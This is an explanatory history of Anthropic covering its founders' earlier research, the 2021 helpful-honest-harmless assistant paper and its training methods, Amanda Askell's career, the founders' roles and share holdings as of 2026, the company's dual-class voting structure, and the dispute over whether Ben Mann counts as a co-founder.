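| Paper | Authors | At Anthropic by end of 2021 | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete Problems in AI Safety (2016) | 6 | 2 | Dario Amodei, Olah |
| Learning from human preferences (2017) | 6 | 2 | Dario Amodei, Brown |
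| Scaling laws (January 2020) | 10 | 5 | Dario Amodei, Brown, Henighan, Kaplan, McCandlish |
| Zoom In, on image circuits (March 2020) | 6 | 1 | Olah |
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | 31 | 8 | Dario Amodei, Askell, Brown, Clark, Henighan, Kaplan, Mann, McCandlish |

Half of the people who wrote the scaling-laws paper moved to Anthropic, including both who led the research. Of the 21 people who worked on GPT-3 but not on the scaling laws, only Askell, Clark and Mann moved. Anthropic therefore took most of OpenAI's leading experts on how models scale, but about a quarter of the people who had built its largest model. OpenAI still had Radford, Sutskever and most of the engineers.

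Anthropic's first announcement credited the team with earlier research on seven subjects, including all five in the table. Each claim is accurate, because at least one person on the team had done the work. But the preferences paper's main author, Christiano, had gone elsewhere, and Olah was the only member of his old team to join Anthropic.

Relations with the people who did not join were good, at least among researchers. Christiano discussed the assistant with Anthropic's researchers, and Jan Leike and Jeffrey Wu of OpenAI commented on a draft of the paper.

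### Helpful, honest and harmless

Askell and colleagues called an AI system aligned if it is "helpful, honest, and harmless". A helpful system attempts the task, asks for missing details, and points out when a request is misguided. If asked how to build a website in assembly language, which controls the processor directly, it might suggest an easier approach. An honest system gives accurate information and is right 80% of the time when it claims to be 80% sure. It also admits what it can't do, and doesn't just copy the tone of a modest expert. A harmless system avoids insults and discrimination, and refuses to help with dangerous acts such as building a bomb.

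These aims conflict whenever a user wants help with something harmful. The researchers accepted that their terms were vague, and said whoever deploys a system has to take responsibility for what those terms mean in practice. They preferred a broad definition because a general assistant can go wrong in many ways, and a narrow test would miss most of them. They expected to learn exactly which problems were hard if they failed. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had made the same argument in 2016, when Amodei used an imaginary cleaning robot as the example, but the researchers now had a system that people could talk to.

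Their training method came directly from OpenAI. They built seven transformers, with 13 million, 42 million, 197 million, 810 million, 2.7 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters, to see how each result changed with size. These counts exclude embeddings, as in Kaplan's scaling study. The training text was mostly filtered web pages and books, as for GPT-3, plus about 10% Python code.

Anthropic trained each model on 400 billion tokens. By the usual rule, the largest took 6 × 52 billion × 400 billion, or about 1.2 × 10²³ operations, roughly 40% of GPT-3's total. That was a lot for a company less than a year old. For that much computing, Kaplan's formula gives a much larger model, with very roughly 150 to 250 billion parameters. Anthropic used nearly eight tokens per parameter, compared with fewer than two for GPT-3, which put it closer to what DeepMind recommended the following spring.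 The paper doesn't explain the choice, but running costs may have mattered, since many people had to talk to the model.

### An assistant made from a prompt

The simplest way to get an assistant was to prompt a model to act as one. Kaplan and Olsson wrote 14 imaginary conversations, totalling 4,600 words, between a person and a polite, accurate assistant. When a user's question followed these conversations, the models tended to answer in the same manner. None of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, but the models often avoided harmful behaviour anyway.

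The team tested this with about 200 questions they wrote themselves, each with a better and a worse answer. The prompt improved the models' choices, and larger models gained more. The models did best on the honesty questions. The researchers found this ironic because the same models plainly made things up in conversation. The questions seem to have measured knowledge as much as honesty.

Researchers often worry about an "alignment tax", meaning that a safer model might be worse at its job. On programming tests, the prompt lowered the smaller models' scores but slightly raised those of the two largest. On another test, predicting the last word of a passage, it slightly lowered scores for models of every size. A tax that shrinks as models grow was good news for a company that planned to build large ones, though a prompt is a very mild form of control.

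A long prompt takes up space and computing time in every conversation, so the team trained copies of the models to behave as if the prompt were always there. They called this context distillation. The copy's penalty was

*D*(*p*₀(*X* | *C*), *p*(*X*)).

Here *p*₀(*X* | *C*) is the original model's predictions for some text *X* given the conversations *C*, and *p*(*X*) is the copy's predictions without them. *D* (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the copy's predictions are from the original's, and it is zero when they match.

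Distillation differs from training on the conversations. If a prompt contains the numbers from 1 to 63, a model will predict 64 next. A model trained on those numbers becomes more likely to write such a list, but not more likely to start at 64. Distillation copies the effect of having the text in the prompt. It worked about as well as the prompt on many of the tests, although people who compared the two chose the prompted version about 53% of the time.

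Online workers also compared about 6,000 pairs of answers from models of different sizes. The ratings rose steadily from 197 million parameters to 13 billion, then hardly changed at 52 billion. The researchers doubted that the two largest models were equally good. They thought the workers had too little training, and too much reason to hurry, to notice the difference. That is plausible, but the researchers had no separate test of the workers. If they were right, this was an early case of the oversight problem that Amodei and Olah had described in 2016.

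### What preference models added

The paper's main experiments compared two ways of teaching a model what people want. In imitation learning, the model trains on good answers and learns to produce similar ones. A preference model trains on pairs of answers, one better than the other, and learns to score the better one higher. The training penalty follows the rule that Christiano, Amodei, Brown and their colleagues used for video clips in 2017. The main change was that a large language model produced the scores, so it began with a lot of knowledge about the text it was judging.

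The researchers compared preference models with imitation on nine tasks. Three tasks had answers that were better or worse by degrees: choosing between summaries of an article, picking the most sensible continuation of a scene, and deciding which of two situations was more pleasant. Preference models did much better than imitation on these, and their advantage tended to grow with model size. The two methods did about equally well on the other six tasks, such as judging whether a piece of code passed its tests, where answers were simply right or wrong.

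The reason for the difference is fairly intuitive. When answers vary in quality, a model trained by imitation has to learn either from only the few best ones or from mediocre ones as well. A preference model can make use of the mediocre ones because the comparisons show that they are worse. People mostly judge an assistant's answers as better or worse, rather than right or wrong, so the result was encouraging for training an assistant on human preferences.

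The results were less conclusive for tasks with right and wrong answers. Another group had recently found, on mathematics problems, that a model trained to check answers improved faster with more data than one trained to imitate them. Askell and colleagues suggested that the results differed because the other group had only thousands of examples, while their own code models had seen millions of Python files and were already good at imitation.

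Human comparisons are expensive, so the team also looked for a way to use fewer of them. They first trained the preference models on millions of public judgments, such as votes on Stack Exchange (a question-and-answer site) and Reddit, and reversals of vandalism on Wikipedia. They then trained the models on a small set of comparisons for the task itself. The first stage helped models with more than about a billion parameters, most of all when the second stage had only 500 comparisons.

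For this stage, labeling examples as good or bad worked better than ranking them, with accuracy about 5 percentage points higher at 500 pairs and 2 points higher at 5,000. This surprised some of the researchers because rankings had been so useful in the main experiments. They suspected that a model that has learned exactly how Reddit users rank comments must unlearn some of it before it can rank anything else, and an experiment with artificial data supported this.

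Anthropic had not yet used its preference models' scores to train an assistant by reinforcement learning, but it had done so by the time it announced its next funding round, of $580 million, in 2022. The researchers also acknowledged that their comparisons of training methods could help people build more capable systems with no regard for safety, and that a reliable way of giving a model human values would work just as well for giving it a censor's values.

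### Olah's first paper on language models

Later that December, in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) began to work out the mechanisms inside language models, as Olah's OpenAI team had done for an image classifier. A normal transformer alternates attention layers, which move information between tokens, with layers of neurons, which process it further. The group studied tiny models with at most two attention layers and no neurons, and found mechanisms they called induction heads. If a text mentions "Nurse Okafor" and later repeats the word "Nurse", an induction head finds the word that followed "Nurse" the first time and makes the model more likely to predict "Okafor" again. This takes two layers because the first must record, at each word, which word came before it. The group thought induction heads explained how these small models learn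 from their prompts, an ability GPT-3 had become known for. Neurons were still the main obstacle. They account for about two-thirds of a normal transformer's parameters, and the group had found few that it could interpret. Olah led the project and discovered the induction heads, working mainly with Elhage, Neel Nanda and Olsson. The group later published a correction because a programming error had made the connections between heads look simpler in one diagram than they were.

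### Amanda Askell

Among the people who came from OpenAI, Askell changed her work the most. She grew up in Scotland, studied philosophy at Dundee and Oxford, and finished a doctorate at New York University in 2018. Her thesis was about infinite ethics, the problem of comparing worlds that contain infinitely many people. Adding up everyone's happiness doesn't work in such a world, because making one more person happy leaves an infinite total unchanged. Philosophers can instead use the Pareto principle, under which one world is better than another if somebody is better off in it and nobody is worse off. Askell argued that this principle and a few others that seem just as reasonable imply that nobody can rank a great many pairs of infinite worlds.

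She also had a more everyday interest in how people treat moral views they don't share. In an interview soon after her doctorate, 80,000 Hours used the example of a family that sees a niece's vegetarianism as picky eating and an uncle's opposition to abortion as an attempt to run other people's lives. Askell thought people often fail to see such views as moral positions, and that seeing them that way would change the conversation.

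Askell joined OpenAI's policy team as a research scientist in November 2018. She says she worked there on safety through debate and on human baselines, which measure how well people do a task for comparison with AI. The test of whether readers could recognise GPT-3's news stories was similar work. She also studied competition between AI companies. Her page at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center lists a talk she gave in April 2019 on how companies could compete without cutting corners on safety.

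That July, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) set out the argument in full in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. Most companies have reasons to make safe products, since customers avoid dangerous ones, injured people sue, and governments impose rules. The three OpenAI researchers thought all of these reasons were weaker for AI. Customers can't inspect a complex system any more than passengers can inspect an aircraft's software. The harm may also fall on people who never bought the product, as when a car with faulty brakes hits a pedestrian. Caution also costs money and takes time, so a faster company may overtake a careful one. Each company might therefore take more risk than it wanted to, even if all of them would prefer to be careful together.

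They named five things that make cooperation easier: trust between companies, a large shared benefit if everyone is careful, a small loss for a company that is careful alone, a small gain for one that rushes alone, and a large shared cost if everyone rushes. A simple calculation shows how these work. Suppose a company earns 10 if it and its rival are both careful, 0 if only it is careful, 8 if only it rushes, and 4 if both rush. The numbers are invented. If *p* is the chance that the rival is careful, being careful earns 10*p* on average and rushing earns

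8*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 + 4*p*.

Caution is the better choice when *p* is above two-thirds. If a regulator or angry customers cut the gain from rushing alone from 8 to 4, that threshold falls to 40%. If the gain were 12, no amount of trust would make caution the better choice. Changing the other amounts also shifts the threshold.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield recommended correcting misconceptions about how AI is developing, working together on shared research problems, opening more of companies' work to oversight, and rewarding companies that keep to safety standards. They acknowledged that the problem is much smaller if being first brings little advantage, and cited evidence that latecomers often do better. They also assumed for their analysis that companies care only about profit, but they didn't believe this and warned that describing companies this way could make it true.

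Two years later Askell helped build a new competitor. The 2019 paper contains an argument against doing that, because a company far ahead of its rivals has less reason to trade safety for speed, and Anthropic was likely to narrow OpenAI's lead. A defender of Anthropic could cite the paper's remarks on trust, since a careful competitor makes it safer for others to be careful. But how much safer depends on whether the others believe the competitor is careful, and OpenAI's leaders had little reason to believe that about Anthropic after the way the two groups had parted.

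She reportedly left OpenAI because she thought it gave safety too little priority. According to her profile on The Org, she joined Anthropic in March 2021 as a member of technical staff working on alignment and fine-tuning. This fits her LinkedIn page, which lists her departure in February. For the assistant project, she came up with the three aims of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. She also sketched the first version of the chat interface and helped build it, recruited and trained the people who used it, and ran the first comparisons between models. Her name comes first on the paper only because the main contributors are listed alphabetically.

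Her later work grew out of those three aims. In 2022 she helped develop Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using a written list of principles, then learns from the improved versions. This replaces many of the human judgments of harmful text that the earlier method needed. In 2023 she and Ganguli studied whether models would give less biased answers if a user asked them to avoid stereotypes. The request began to work in models with about 22 billion parameters, and worked better in larger models and in those with more training on human feedback.

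Askell now leads the Anthropic team that works on Claude's character. TIME credited her more than anyone else for the model's friendly, curious manner, and reported that colleagues call her the "Claude whisperer". She has trained Claude to tell users when it is unsure of an answer, which was part of her 2021 definition of honesty.

She is also the main author of the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, which is more than 20,000 words long, according to Lawfare. Its approach comes from virtue ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that starts from good character and judgment instead of fixed rules. Anthropic uses the document in training and to tell the public how it wants Claude to behave. Askell has described generating artificial examples to help models understand and apply it.

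## The founders' jobs since 2022 and who counts as a founder

All seven founders were still at Anthropic when it listed its shares on 19 November 2026. Five days later The Week described them as the people who "now lead" the company. Ben Mann was still there in late October, when a spokesperson said his role had not changed. Most of the eight do roughly what they did in 2021, with more senior titles and far more money to spend. Their moves since then are hard to date because Anthropic's statements rarely give starting dates and the profile sites that do are unreliable.

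### The Amodeis

Dario Amodei is still chief executive and sits on the board. Daniela Amodei is still president and, according to Anthropic's S-1, also chairperson of the board. Kalaycı (2026) writes in *Anthropic'in Önemli İsimleriyle Tanışın*, a Turkish article on the company's leading figures, that she runs the company day to day.

She probably became chair in the months before the listing. When Anthropic announced that Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft, was joining the board, it called her only "Co-founder and President". The Information's organisation chart of 18 May 2026, which already included Liddell, did not mark her as chair either. This suggests she became chair between May and October, although the chart may have left the title out.

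A chair usually leads the board in supervising the chief executive, and Anthropic's chair and chief executive are sister and brother. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the directors, acts as a check. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company.

### Brown, McCandlish and Kaplan

As chief compute officer, Tom Brown negotiates for the computing power and hardware that Anthropic runs on. Komo, an online company directory, already listed him with that title in about June 2026, but it is unclear when he took it. In 2021 he was building the software that spread a model's training over many chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the company's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, compared with the $141 billion it had raised. According to Kalaycı, Anthropic also sent Brown to Washington in 2026 to repair its relations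 with the Trump administration.

Sam McCandlish was chief technology officer until Anthropic hired Rahul Patil from Stripe for that post. Patil took over engineering for products, computing, security and much else. Anthropic announced that McCandlish would become chief architect, continue to lead pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and take on research productivity and the software for reinforcement learning. Neuronfeed dates the change to October 2025. It looks more like a return to the subject he knows best than a demotion. By then the chief technology officer had to keep the service running for more than 300,000 business customers, a job that has little to do with scaling laws.

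The announcement confirms that McCandlish had been chief technology officer but doesn't give his start date. Jared Kaplan is now chief science officer, but the date he took that title is also missing.

Neuronfeed's *Jared Kaplan* says Kaplan also became Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024. The officer oversees the safety assessment before each model release and is in charge of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's published rules on the tests and safeguards its models need as they become more capable. Kalaycı describes Kaplan as running the company's safety protocols in November 2026, so he probably still had the post then.

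But in the same article Kalaycı says McCandlish manages "responsible scaling" and the policies for it. The two descriptions are unlikely to both be right if one officer is in charge. McCandlish may have held the post before Kaplan, in which case Kalaycı was using an old profile of him. Anthropic's description of McCandlish's duties as chief architect does not include the policy.

Kaplan's two roles can conflict. As chief science officer he wants the next model to be more capable, and as Responsible Scaling Officer he may have to hold it back. One argument for combining the roles is that he has studied how capabilities grow for longer than almost anybody and is senior enough for his colleagues to listen. But an outsider would have less to lose by saying no, because Kaplan owns about as much of the company as its chief executive does.

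### Clark, Olah and Mann

Jack Clark ran policy at Anthropic for most of its existence. By October 2026 he headed the Anthropic Institute, which uses the company's research and data to study AI's effects on the economy, cybersecurity and other areas, and tries to explain them to the public. The Komo directory still listed him as policy lead in about June, but directories are often out of date, so he may have moved earlier in the year.

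The new job resembles the work of the AI forecasting service that Clark asked Congress to fund in 2019. An institute inside Anthropic can see how people use Claude more easily than a government office could, but Anthropic has a stake in what the institute forecasts.

Chris Olah's role has changed the least among the founders. He is Anthropic's interpretability research lead, and it is the third employer in a row where he has led interpretability research, if his work at Google counts. According to Kalaycı, he is also interested in AI's effects on human work and in whether models could be conscious.

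His research has moved on, though. In 2020 his team at OpenAI had no solution for neurons with several unrelated meanings. At Anthropic his group took up dictionary learning, a method that looks for meaningful combinations of neurons instead. A second, simpler network learns to rewrite the outputs of many neurons, *x*, as a sum:

*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

Each *d* is a fixed combination of neurons, and each *f* is a number showing how strongly that combination is present. The training penalty rises if the sum is inaccurate or if many *f*s are above zero, so the network learns to describe each moment with a few entries from a very long list. Ideally, cars and dogs then get separate entries even where they share neurons. According to Neuronfeed, the team found millions of patterns in Claude that people can interpret. Nobody can have checked millions by hand, so that figure must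 be based on samples or automatic labels.

Ben Mann, who collected data and built the chat interface in 2021, now leads Anthropic Labs, the company's group for experimental products, with Mike Krieger. Krieger co-founded Instagram and was Anthropic's chief product officer until he moved to Labs in early 2026. Mann may have been there earlier. In July 2026, Mann was among the AI insiders who signed a letter to the US government.

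| Person | Work in 2021 | Change since 2022 | Post in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive | None | Chief executive and director |
| Daniela Amodei | President | Also chair, probably between May and October 2026 | President and chair of the board |
| Tom Brown | Training system | Chief compute officer by about June 2026 | Chief compute officer |
| Jack Clark | Policy | Moved to the Anthropic Institute by October 2026 | Head of the Anthropic Institute |
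| Jared Kaplan | Research on the assistant | Responsible Scaling Officer from October 2024 | Chief science officer, probably also Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Sam McCandlish | Training of the basic models | Chief technology officer until about October 2025 | Chief architect |
| Chris Olah | Interpretability | None | Interpretability research lead |
| Ben Mann | Data and chat interface | Co-lead of Anthropic Labs, with Krieger from early 2026 | Co-lead of Anthropic Labs |

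### Seven nearly equal stakes

Olah, who leads a research group, owns slightly more of Anthropic than Dario Amodei, the chief executive, whereas in many start-ups the chief executive owns far more than any research group leader. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, took the founders' holdings on 30 September 2026 from the S-1's ownership table. The values below use share prices of $58.90, which investors paid in the spring (adjusted for a later share split), and $83, the price in the public offering.

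| Founder | Shares (millions) | Value at $58.90 | Value at $83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom Brown | 244.2 | $14.4 billion | $20.3 billion |
| Chris Olah | 242.9 | $14.3 billion | $20.2 billion |
| Jared Kaplan | 242.4 | $14.3 billion | $20.1 billion |
| Jack Clark | 242.3 | $14.3 billion | $20.1 billion |
| Daniela Amodei | 241.4 | $14.2 billion | $20.0 billion |
| Dario Amodei | 240.6 | $14.2 billion | $20.0 billion |
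| Sam McCandlish | 231.8 | $13.7 billion | $19.2 billion |

The first six holdings are within 1.5% of one another, and McCandlish's is about 4% below the next smallest. The holdings are so similar that the seven almost certainly agreed on equal or nearly equal stakes. Later gifts, sales or family holdings could explain the remaining differences. Dario Amodei, for example, has put 4.6 million shares into donor-advised funds, accounts that hold money for charity. He still votes those shares but no longer owns them, and counting them would put him at the top of the table. Daniela Amodei's figure includes about 264,500 options and stock units that belong to her husband.

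The dollar values are slightly too high because each holding includes about 2.2 million options, which a founder has to pay to turn into shares.

Anthropic did not give a total share count, but Lichtenberg worked one out. The company put 846.8 million shares into a public benefit fund and said they were 5% of the total, counting shares it may still have to issue. The total is therefore about 16.9 billion. Each founder owns about 1.4% of the company, and the seven together own about 10%.

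All seven also sold shares in the offering. Bilanz's *Die sieben Anthropic-Gründer, die kurz davor stehen, Multimilliardäre zu werden* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported the day before trading began that each would sell $250 million of shares and keep about $18 billion. CBS News' *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are worth about $20 billion each* (2026) gave a higher figure a day later. The figures differ mostly because Bilanz's implies a price of about $76 a share, while CBS News used the final $83. At $83, $250 million is about 3 million shares, or just over 1% of a founder's stake.

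The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares. If all seven do so, their combined stake will fall from about 10% of the company to about 2%. If these are ordinary shares, the founders would also lose most of their votes.

### One share with 50.1% of the vote

Anthropic dealt with that by separating the votes from the money. Weinberg and Pau (2026), in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, reported in August that the company was preparing stock with extra votes for Dario Amodei and the other co-founders, to help protect them from pressure by outside shareholders. The S-1 showed that this stock was a special Class F share, held by the Founder LLC, with 50.1% of the general vote. The share pays nothing, and issuing new stock can't dilute it.

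Lichtenberg (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that a founder could give away 98% of their shares and keep the same say over the Class F vote. By contrast, in companies that attach extra votes to each founder's own shares, founders lose voting power whenever they give shares away.

The public buys Class A shares, which have one vote each but together can never exceed 49.9% of the vote. Anthropic tells these buyers that they generally can't affect the outcome of a vote. The founders' shares are also Class A. If the founders voted all their shares the same way as the Class F share, they would add about 10% of the remaining 49.9%, for a total of at least 55% of the vote. The true figure is higher, because partners such as Amazon and Google mostly hold Class N shares, which count towards the company's 16.9 billion shares but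 normally have no vote.

A majority of the founders decides how the Founder LLC votes. If no majority agrees, the LLC must divide its votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares. Suppose the founders are deadlocked over a merger and the Class A votes split 60 to 40 in favour. The LLC then casts 30.06 percentage points for the merger and 20.04 against, which leaves the overall result at 60 to 40. The other shareholders only have a real say when the founders can't agree. That shouldn't happen often, since a yes-or-no vote in which all seven members take part can't end in a tie.

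Dina reported that each of the seven founders may name successors in order of preference, and that these lists are confidential. Investors therefore can't find out who might inherit part of the control. The Class F share disappears once the LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. If that rule counts only the original seven, as Lichtenberg's description suggests, a successor can take a founder's place but can't stop the share from disappearing after five founders have gone.

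### What the founders can't decide alone

The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and the Class F share carries no power over those directors. The Trust holds a single Class T share, which also pays nothing and has no expiry date. Anthropic's board had seven members in May 2026, so the Trust would choose at least four and the founders could choose at most three. The two Amodeis were the only founders on the board.

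The founders can therefore block a takeover that every other shareholder wants, but they can't elect most of the directors who supervise the chief executive. Through the LLC, even the five founders without a board seat now have a vote on the company's future, which none of the seven had at OpenAI.

How much the Trust restrains the founders is debatable. Mowshowitz, who read the S-1 closely, concluded that the founders "will largely run Anthropic indefinitely", because together with the employees they can overrule the Trust. Employees get Class E stock, which has no economic value and lets them vote only on limited matters, presumably including whether to overrule the Trust. Mowshowitz expected the Trust to run the company only after enough founders had left.

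Anthropic can reply that the founders would need their staff's support, which they might not get if they were abandoning the company's purpose. But employees who own stock in a fast-growing company could also lose a good deal if the Trust is cautious, so they may not judge such a dispute neutrally.

Mowshowitz also thought the Trust looked like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. Its membership in October 2026 supports his view. The four trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a health charity; Richard Fontaine of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. A fifth seat was empty. The Information still listed the alignment researcher Paul Christiano as a trustee in May, but he was not among the four.

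### The footnote about Ben Mann

In a footnote on page 248 of the S-1, which Dina quotes, Anthropic wrote that Mann "is often referred to as a co-founder" and had been part of the company since its founding in January 2021. Anthropic added that he is not a member of the Founder LLC, will not help decide how the Class F share is voted, and is not included in the document's other references to co-founders.

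Zara Stone of the San Francisco Standard noticed the omission on the day of the filing and asked about it. The spokesperson replied that it was "still fair to refer to him as a cofounder". Stone also looked up how the company had counted before:

| Date | Occasion | Was Mann counted? |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Dario Amodei told a Bloomberg event that Anthropic had seven co-founders | No |
| December 2024 | Anthropic released a video conversation among its co-founders, with seven people in it | No |
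| August 2026 | Anthropic created a web page about its leadership | No, he was missing from it |
| 14 October 2026 | Anthropic opened its Singapore office and mentioned "cofounder Ben Mann" | Yes |
| 26 October 2026 | Anthropic filed the S-1 | No, by an explicit footnote |
| Late October 2026 | The spokesperson answered the San Francisco Standard | Yes |

Outsiders have been just as inconsistent. A 2025 podcast listing called Mann "Anthropic co-founder", but The Information counted seven founders in May 2026. Komo grouped Mann with Olah as "early-team members", which is wrong about Olah under any definition of founder.

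It is more likely that a core of seven founders existed from early on than that Anthropic dropped Mann when it divided up control. Dario Amodei gave the number as seven in 2024, long before the filing, and the author lists of December 2021 had set Mann apart from the founders. People inside and outside the company probably called him a co-founder because he had been there from the beginning and nobody had much reason to object. The timing gives some support to the other explanation, since only twelve days separate the Singapore announcement and the footnote.

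Anthropic's lawyers had to define "co-founder" more strictly in the S-1 than a press release would require, because the definition determines who shares 50.1% of the vote. The definition also affects Mann. Class E stock goes to employees but not to co-founders, and the S-1 does not treat him as a co-founder, so he should presumably receive it like any other employee.

The footnote does not give the reason. Mann may have declined to join the LLC, the seven may have decided not to invite him, or he may have had a different agreement with the company from the start. Anthropic has said only that his role did not change.

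### Who qualifies

Much of the disagreement over the number of founders disappears once it is clear what the word is supposed to mean.

| Meaning of "founder" | The seven | Ben Mann | Anyone else? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present at the start, in January 2021 | Yes | Yes | Possibly |
| Holder of a founder's stake | Yes, about 1.4% each | Unknown | None known |
| Named as a co-founder in the S-1 | Yes | No | No |
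| Called a co-founder by Anthropic | Yes | Sometimes | None known |

The best argument for counting Mann as a founder is that he was there at the start, which Anthropic accepts. But defining a founder as anyone who was there at the start may include too many people. Tom Henighan left OpenAI at about the same time as Mann, and Nicholas Joseph left in January 2021. If either started at Anthropic that month, he would also qualify, yet lists of founders usually include neither. Amanda Askell joined in March, so by this definition she is an early employee rather than a founder.

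The size of a person's stake would be a more objective test of who counts as a founder if Mann's were public. He isn't in the ownership table, but his holding isn't necessarily small. Companies have to list only their directors, their top executives and anyone who owns more than 5%, so the table can leave out someone with 1.4% who is in none of those groups. Mann could own as much as Brown or a tenth as much.

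Only the S-1's list of seven founders matters for questions about who controls Anthropic. But a history of how the company began would be misleading without Mann, because he came from OpenAI with the others and led important work in the first year. The phrase "seven founders and Ben Mann" is clumsy but accurate for both purposes.
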